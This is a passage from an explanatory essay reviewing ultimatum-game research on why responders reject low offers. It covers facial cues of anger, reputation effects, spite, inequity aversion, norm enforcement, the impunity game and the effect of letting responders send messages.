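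Huck and Oechssler describe how a taste for revenge could spread even if proposers can't tell who will reject. Rejecting a small offer costs the responder little and the proposer a lot, and in a small group those proposers are the responder's own competitors. In their model, the taste for revenge takes hold from any starting point only if the low offer is less than 1/*N* of the sum, where *N* is the size of the group. If the low offer is a tenth of the sum, the group must have fewer than ten members, and if it is a fifth, fewer than five. In larger groups, vengeful players last only if there are enough of them to begin with.

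### Reading a temper in a face

Van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014), in *Predictably Angry*, tested whether people can spot a rejecter in advance. In Tilburg, the Netherlands, they photographed 131 students with neutral expressions before telling them what game they would play. The students then acted as responders. Each proposer had 9 euros and could offer either 2 or 5. Sixty-nine proposers offered 2 euros, and 20 responders rejected that offer.

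In Amsterdam, 128 observers looked at pairs of these photographs. One person in each pair had rejected the low offer and the other had accepted it, and observers earned money for picking the rejecter. They were right 54.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The published version, *Predictably angry* (2018), reports that observers did 10 percent better than guessing, which means about 55 percent correct.

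This result is unlikely to be due to chance, but it did not hold under other conditions. Other observers in the 2014 version watched short silent videos of the same people and were right 51.7 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. In a second game, responders stated in advance which offers they would accept, and observers could not pick out those with high minimums. Van Leeuwen and colleagues had expected such decisions to be less emotional and therefore harder to predict.

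In the Tilburg game, a hint as weak as the one from the photographs would not have changed what a selfish proposer should do. Offering 2 euros leaves the proposer 7 if the responder accepts, while offering 5 leaves a safe 4, so the low offer is better unless the chance of rejection is above three in seven, or 43 percent. The actual rate was 29 percent. If a face gives a yes-or-no hint that is right 55 percent of the time, a responder who looks like a rejecter has about a 33 percent chance of being one, which is still below 43 percent.

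Observers of photographs identified the rejecter more accurately, 61.8 percent of the time, when that person was one of the seven whom the researchers classed as angriest. The best clue was facial asymmetry. Someone who always chose the more asymmetric of the two faces would have been right 69 percent of the time, although the researchers do not know why asymmetry and rejection should be related.

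It is less certain that the observers were detecting anger. Webcams and face-reading software recorded only 25 responders' reactions to the low offer, and six of those responders rejected it. These six looked angrier on average than the accepters, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. For everyone else, the researchers estimated anger from facial asymmetry, so their finding that observers did best with angry rejecters is partly about asymmetry. The 2018 version does report that anger at a low offer is associated with rejection.

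The observers in Amsterdam made guesses rather than offers, so the experiment doesn't show that hot-tempered responders get more money. Van Leeuwen and colleagues describe a study by Jaschke, Primes and Koppensteiner (2013) in which proposers saw photographs of their responders. Proposers offered more to people who looked trustworthy, although looking trustworthy was unrelated to the minimum a responder would accept. Responders who looked dominant had lower minimums, but proposers did not offer them less.

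### Reacting to an angry expression

Proposers can also react to an expression that someone puts on during the bargaining, whether or not it reflects a lasting temper. In the film-clip experiment described earlier, an angry face helped responders who demanded more than half. Van Leeuwen and colleagues point out that the responders in the clips were actors who never made a real decision. The experiment shows that looking angry can pay but gives no evidence that people who look angry are more likely to reject.

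If anything, the result should worry a defender of Frank, since the actors could produce a profitable expression on request. Facial expressions may be easy enough to control for bargaining, even if they are harder to control than words, as a psychologist quoted in PsyPost's *Angry faces back up verbal threats, making them seem more credible* (2014) says. Before the Tilburg game, Van Leeuwen and colleagues had also filmed the responders acting out anger and other emotions. According to the face-reading software, those who later accepted the low offer had looked just as angry when acting as those who rejected it.

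A threatening face can also lower offers. Majidi and Borhani (2025), in *The Impact of Threatening Facial Expressions on Negotiation*, asked 50 students in Iran to imagine recruiting marketers for a chain of clothing stores they managed. Each student saw 30 faces and decided what percentage of the sales profit to offer each marketer. The researchers had altered some neutral photographs to look more threatening and others to look less threatening. They told the students that every marketer had a minimum and would probably reject anything below it, so signs of toughness should have been useful.

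The 47 students included in the analysis offered an average of 22.4 percent to the more threatening faces and 26.2 percent to the less threatening ones. An eye tracker showed that they looked longer at the eyes of the more threatening faces, so they had not overlooked the threat. Majidi and Borhani suggest that in a cooperative setting people take a threatening look as a reason for distrust or retaliation, and so concede less.

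The students were not dividing real money, and no marketer could reject their offers, so they risked nothing by lowballing a hostile-looking person. The anger in the faces was also not tied to any demand. Majidi and Borhani cite an earlier study by Lelieveld and colleagues, in which people conceded more when the anger was directed at their offer, but not when it was directed at them. A generally menacing face may seem more like the second kind of anger. The commitment argument holds only if proposers think that a better offer will prevent a rejection, and an altered photograph gives them little reason to think so.

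### Learning from past decisions

A record of past rejections is much easier to read than a face, and a responder can build one only by turning money down. Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *The nature of human altruism*, had people play ten ultimatum games in a row, dividing 10 units of money with a new partner each time. Responders stated the smallest amount they would accept. In one of two conditions, proposers could see what their current responder had rejected in earlier games.

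Minimum acceptable offers averaged about 3 units when past decisions were hidden and more than 4 when proposers could see them. Minimums changed as soon as players switched conditions, in either order. Of 94 responders, 82 percent set a higher minimum when they could build a reputation, and proposers responded by offering more. This is better evidence than any of the face studies provides that proposers will offer more to a responder they have reason to think is tough.

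Most responders raised their minimums on purpose when there was something to gain, as a patient, calm bargainer would, so this is not evidence that their toughness was emotional. Akdeniz and Van Veelen argue that such posturing is worthwhile only if some responders are in fact committed. This follows from backward induction. In the tenth and last game there are no future proposers to impress, so a responder known to care only about money would accept any offer, whatever they had rejected before. A reputation for toughness would then be worthless in that game, so there would be no reason to protect it in the ninth, and so on back to the first. But if some responders would reject a low offer even in the last game, a past rejection might have come from one of them, so others can profit by acting the same way in earlier games.

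The responders whose decisions stayed hidden fit this argument. They could not influence later proposers, and the difference between the two conditions suggests they understood this. On average, they still rejected offers below about 3 units.

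## Whether spite, fairness or norm enforcement explains rejection better

Responders who know that no later proposer will learn of their decision still turn down low offers, so they must want something other than better offers in future. They may want to hurt the proposer, avoid an unequal outcome or uphold a norm. Identifying the motive wouldn't explain how people came to have it. People eat sugar, for example, because they like the taste, and they probably like the taste because sugar helped to feed their ancestors.

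Frank argues that a known readiness to reject brings better offers. His argument is mainly about why people have the motive to reject, so it could be right whether responders reject purely out of spite or purely from a love of equality. Their motives are still useful evidence. If a feeling evolved because it influences proposers, it should depend on whether the proposer could have offered more and whether a rejection would hurt them.

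### Spite

One clear advantage of spite as an explanation is that it can evolve even if proposers can't recognize spiteful responders, as in Huck and Oechssler's model of small groups. Hamilton's rule, a standard result in evolutionary biology, limits when this can happen. Under the rule, a trait that makes its carriers help others spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* measures how much likelier than average the recipient is to carry the same trait. Harm is a negative benefit, so spite can spread only if *r* is negative, meaning that its victims are less likely than average to be spiteful themselves.

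A responder who rejects *x* dollars out of $10 loses *x* and costs the proposer 10 − *x*. Rejection therefore spreads if −*r*(10 − *x*) is greater than *x*, where *r* is the responder's relatedness to the proposer. For an offer of $1, *r* must be below −1/9, and for an offer of $4 it must be below −2/3.

In a group of *N* people who compete only with each other, *r* is −1/(*N* − 1), because nobody plays against themselves and so each type meets its own kind slightly less often than its share of the group would suggest. With this value, the rule favors rejecting offers below 1/*N* of the sum, the same limit that Huck and Oechssler found. Spite of this kind would produce the 27 percent average minimum seen in experiments only in groups of three or fewer. Huck and Oechssler say that the even splits in their model do not come from "true fairness."

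In larger groups, something else would have to make spiteful people meet each other less often than chance would predict, which biologists call negative assortment. Patrick Forber and Rory Smead added negative assortment to a model of the ultimatum game in 2014 and found that it made fair offers more likely to evolve, along with spite. Alex Shaw, a researcher at the University of Chicago, objects in The Columbia Chronicle's *Spite is the other side of fairness, study says* that negative assortment strong enough for this is very unlikely. He adds that people are fair in some situations and unfair in others, which the model can't capture. Smead replies that the model describes whole populations, not daily encounters.

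Shaw's second point also counts against spite as a motive. People who reject low offers are not spiteful in every situation. In the trust game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to return. Recipients often return some, although they could keep it all. Akdeniz and Van Veelen argue that general spite can't explain this, or why many people will give up their own money to benefit someone else when there is no bargaining.

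Some rejecters do seem to be spiteful, though. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, compared how people responded to low offers with how they divided money in the dictator game, where the other player has no say. In two large experiments, they found two groups of rejecters, one that shared fairly in the dictator game and one that was spiteful. A low offer must have provoked the fair-minded group's wish to harm, as it does in Frank's account of anger.

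### Inequity aversion

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they have the smaller share. In their model, a responder who receives *x* while the proposer keeps *y* values the outcome at *x* − α(*y* − *x*) when the proposer has more, and at *x* − β(*x* − *y*) when the responder does. α measures how much the responder minds being behind, and β how much they mind being ahead.

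If the sum is 1 and the offer *x* is less than half, the proposer keeps 1 − *x* and is ahead by 1 − 2*x*. Accepting is worth *x* − α(1 − 2*x*) to the responder, and rejecting is worth 0 because both get nothing. The responder therefore accepts if *x* is at least α/(1 + 2α). Akdeniz and Van Veelen use an α of 2/3 as an illustration, which gives a minimum of 2/7 of the sum, or about 29 percent. This is close to the experimental average. An α of 2 gives a minimum of 40 percent, and the minimum stays below half however large α is. Unlike simple spite, the model therefore explains why responders don't insist on more than half.

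However, the model depends only on the money each player ends up with. Akdeniz and Van Veelen cite two experiments in which responders' choices depended on more than that. Blount found in 1995 that responders reject fewer unequal offers when a computer makes them. Falk and colleagues found in 2003 that responders also reject an unequal offer less often when the proposer's only alternative was an even more unequal split. The responder chooses between the same two outcomes in each comparison, so a fixed α predicts no difference. Responders still rejected some of the computer's offers, and a dislike of inequality may explain those rejections.

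We would expect these results if rejection evolved to influence proposers. Anger cannot deter a computer or draw a fairer offer from someone who is unable to make one. But anyone who simply wants to punish bad behavior would make the same distinctions, wherever that desire came from.

Fehr and Schmidt did not try to explain how inequity aversion evolved. One suggestion is that people acquired it in other interactions and bring it to the ultimatum game by habit. Akdeniz and Van Veelen doubt this because the usual models of those interactions follow Hamilton's rule. A person's relatedness to a partner is a single number, so the rule can favor either kindness or spite toward that partner, but not kindness when ahead and spite when behind.

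### Norm enforcement

Responders may also reject low offers to uphold a norm of fair sharing. According to the theory of strong reciprocity, people have a general taste for fairness that leads them to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment, even when doing so leaves them worse off. If so, people who punish unfair offers should also tend to be generous and trustworthy.

In *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game*, Yamagishi and colleagues (2012) had the same people play several games and found no correlation between rejecting unfair offers and behaving well in the dictator game, the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma. Responders' answers to questions after the experiment suggested that they were refusing to let the proposer put them in an inferior position. In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) likewise found that extraordinarily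 altruistic adults rejected unfair offers no more often than other people, although people who described themselves as more altruistic did reject more.

Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, found a clearer link between prosociality and rejection. They classed responders as prosocial or individualistic by how they divided money with someone else in a separate task. Prosocial responders rejected 46 percent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game, while individualistic responders rejected 27 percent. Brañas-Garza and colleagues describe two kinds of rejecter, which could help reconcile these findings. If both the fairest and the most spiteful people reject low offers, the overall correlation between rejection and kindness could be close to zero and would vary with the mix of people in the sample.

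Norms also offer a rival account of how rejection originated. Groups with useful norms may have outcompeted other groups, so that people came to enforce those norms even at a personal loss. An equal division doesn't create any more money, but it could still help the group, because food or money usually does more for someone who has little. Akdeniz and Van Veelen point to an experiment by Kagel and colleagues that fits this account poorly. Players divided chips that were worth three times as much to one player as to the other. A norm that served the group would lead proposers to offer more chips when the responder valued them more, but they offered fewer.

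Akdeniz and Van Veelen also note that a mafia boss who destroys a business for not paying protection money is rejecting an offer, but not for the good of the group. The boss gains because other businesses then pay. On their account, commitment benefits the person who is committed, while on the group account it benefits whoever deals with the proposer next.

Gale and colleagues (1995) and Rand and colleagues (2013) suggested that rejection is a mistake that persists because refusing a tiny offer loses the responder so little money that evolution or learning is slow to remove it. Akdeniz and Van Veelen (2023), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, reply that the most common minimum acceptable offers should then be near zero. In their pooled data from eight experiments, however, more responders set a minimum between a quarter and half of the sum than below a quarter.

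### Rejections that cost the proposer nothing

In the impunity game, a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing, but the proposer keeps the share they claimed. A purely spiteful responder should never reject, since rejecting gives up money without hurting anyone. An inequity-averse responder should never reject either, because rejecting puts them further behind the proposer. If the offer is $2 out of $10, accepting leaves the responder $6 behind and rejecting leaves them $8 behind.

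In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009), Yamagishi and colleagues nevertheless found that 30 to 40 percent of responders rejected unfair offers in this game, compared with 60 to 70 percent in the ultimatum game. The rate was similar in a private version, where the proposer would never learn of the rejection. They concluded that anger or moral disgust makes people disregard the immediate consequences of their actions. In their view, this keeps people's behavior consistent and earns them a reputation for reliable commitment.

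Buskens and colleagues got a very different result with 156 students in Utrecht. Responders rejected 33.3 percent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5 percent in the impunity game. Yet they reported more anger at unfair offers in the impunity game, with an average rating of 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4. Being unable to punish the proposer seems to have made them both angrier and more willing to take the money.

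Between these two studies, Ma, Li and colleagues (2012) ran a stricter test of privacy in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*. They pointed out that Yamagishi's participants might have felt watched, because they had handed their decisions to an experimenter in sealed envelopes or entered them on a computer. Ma, Li and colleagues had students in Hefei, China, each draw an envelope containing an offer of 2 yuan out of 10, along with the money. Each student went into a cubicle, took the money or left it in the envelope, then sealed the envelope and dropped it into a ballot box. Some students had an experimenter in the cubicle with them, and others were alone.

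| Experiment | Ultimatum game | Impunity game, proposer learns of rejection | Impunity game, proposer never learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamagishi and colleagues | 60–70% | 30–40% | About the same |
| Ma and colleagues, experimenter watching | Not played | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| Ma and colleagues, empty cubicle | Not played | 52.6% | 31.3% |
| Buskens and colleagues | 33.3% | Not played | 6.5% |

Rejections fell by almost half when nobody could find out about them, so many of the students must have cared how they looked to the proposer or the experimenter. But 31.3 percent still refused the money. Ma and colleagues attribute these refusals to negative emotions, though they inferred this by ruling out reputation, not by measuring anger. Only 2 yuan was at stake, and some refusals may have had nothing to do with unfairness. In the same experiment, 7.6 percent of students in the fully private condition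 said they would reject an imaginary even split, and 26.1 percent said they would reject an imaginary offer of 9 yuan out of 10.

Neither privacy nor wording explains why Buskens and colleagues found so few rejections. Their responders entered decisions on a computer, so they had less privacy than the students in the empty cubicle. Yamagishi and colleagues had suggested that an earlier experiment found few rejections in the impunity game because it avoided the words "accept" and "reject," but Buskens and colleagues used those words.

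A more likely reason is how the researchers generated the offers. In Hefei there were no proposers, although the students believed there were. Yamagishi and colleagues controlled the offers in some of their studies, and in another asked responders to decide in advance about a range of possible offers. Buskens and colleagues object that participants may doubt whether such decisions affect a real person. A responder who doubts this has less reason to treat the two games differently.

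In Utrecht, proposers and responders sat in the same laboratory and played 48 games with changing partners. Proposers chose between an even split and keeping 80 percent without knowing which of the two games they were playing, so unfair offers were equally common in both. They saw only their total earnings, after the last game. Responders knew which game they were in and switched between the two every 12 rounds. The Utrecht design is the better test of whether the consequences matter to responders, but the switching may have made it especially obvious that rejecting was pointless in one game, and so made the difference between the games unusually large.

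Buskens and colleagues treat their result as evidence against emotional commitment. It is strong evidence against the version in which anger makes people ignore consequences. Even the 2009 figures fit that version only partly, since rejections fell by about half when rejecting an offer could no longer hurt the proposer.

But a commitment to retaliate has no purpose where retaliation is impossible. A selfish proposer in the impunity game keeps $8 whether or not the responder takes the other $2, so he would have no reason to offer more even if he knew the responder would refuse. Anger that evolved to win better offers should therefore lead responders to reject low offers in the ultimatum game but rarely in the impunity game, as happened in Utrecht. Similarly, in Frank's briefcase story, even an angry Jones would have no reason to give up a day's pay to go to court if the thief were sure to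 walk free.

Frank's comparison of resentment to a tax on accepting implies the opposite. If accepting an insulting offer is what hurts, a responder should refuse it whether or not the proposer suffers. Some people seem to feel this way, perhaps including many of those who left 2 yuan in an envelope. The feeling also fits the wish to avoid an inferior position that Yamagishi and colleagues described in 2012. In Utrecht, though, it was rarely strong enough to make people give up money.

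The physical measurements from Utrecht are harder for Frank to explain. Four responders in each session wore electrodes that recorded activity in their brains and in the muscles used to frown and smile. Unfair offers made them frown slightly more, but those who frowned more were no more likely to reject. Prosocial responders with a pattern of resting brain activity linked to anger did not reject more often either. A different brain response did predict rejection among prosocial responders. It occurs about a quarter of a second after an offer appears, and researchers associate it with violated expectations. It predicted more rejections at one electrode and fewer at another nearby, which Buskens and colleagues interpret as a shift in the location of the response.

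These findings are correlations, as Buskens and colleagues acknowledge, and come from a small group who each received only about 20 unfair offers. In the Tilburg photograph experiment, anger at a low offer went with rejection, but the Utrecht results suggest that a lasting attachment to fairness may commit responders to rejection more than momentary anger does. Frank's argument allows for either. Buskens and colleagues tentatively favor a desire to retaliate against the proposer over a dislike of inequality as the explanation, partly because responders kept frowning after a rejection had left both players with nothing.

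### Giving responders another outlet

If responders want proposers to feel their displeasure, they might be content to tell them about it instead of rejecting the offer. Xiao and Houser (2005), in *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior*, had 148 pairs of American students play a single ultimatum game for $20. In 86 pairs, the responder could write a message, which the proposer received with the decision. The message could not improve the offer, since the proposer had already made it and the pair would not play again.

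When responders could not write messages, they rejected 12 of 20 offers of $4 or less (60 percent). When they could, they rejected 6 of 19 (32 percent). Most of those who could write messages and received these low offers wrote something angry or disapproving, and many still took the money. One responder wrote "You are lucky I'm broke!" and accepted $4.

Xiao and Houser suggest that writing might replace rejecting because it relieves the emotion, punishes the proposer in another way, or lets responders take the money without seeming to accept an inferior position. Later experiments with other games help to separate these explanations. *Generalized Negative Reciprocity in the Dictator Game* found that writing to an unfair player eased negative emotions, apparently whether or not the experimenter passed the message on. But in a prisoner's dilemma, *Communicating emotions, but not expressing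 them privately, reduces moral punishment* found that people punished less only when their partner would receive the message. Feeling better may therefore not be enough to stop people from punishing, and they may need the other person to know what they think.

Letting responders send messages could greatly change the proposer's incentives. Without messages, responders rejected half of the $4 offers, so a proposer who kept $16 earned $8 on average. With messages, they rejected only 3 of 15, which raised the average to $12.80. Responders rejected roughly a tenth of $8 offers in both conditions, so those offers earned the proposer about $10.80. The chance to complain therefore made the $4 offer the most profitable one, although with two more rejections in the message group it would have earned less than the $8 offer. Proposers knew that responders could write to them, but their offers did not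 differ significantly between the two conditions.

Some of these responders seem to have abandoned the commitment once they had just a pen and a blank card, which makes it weaker than Schelling's bet.
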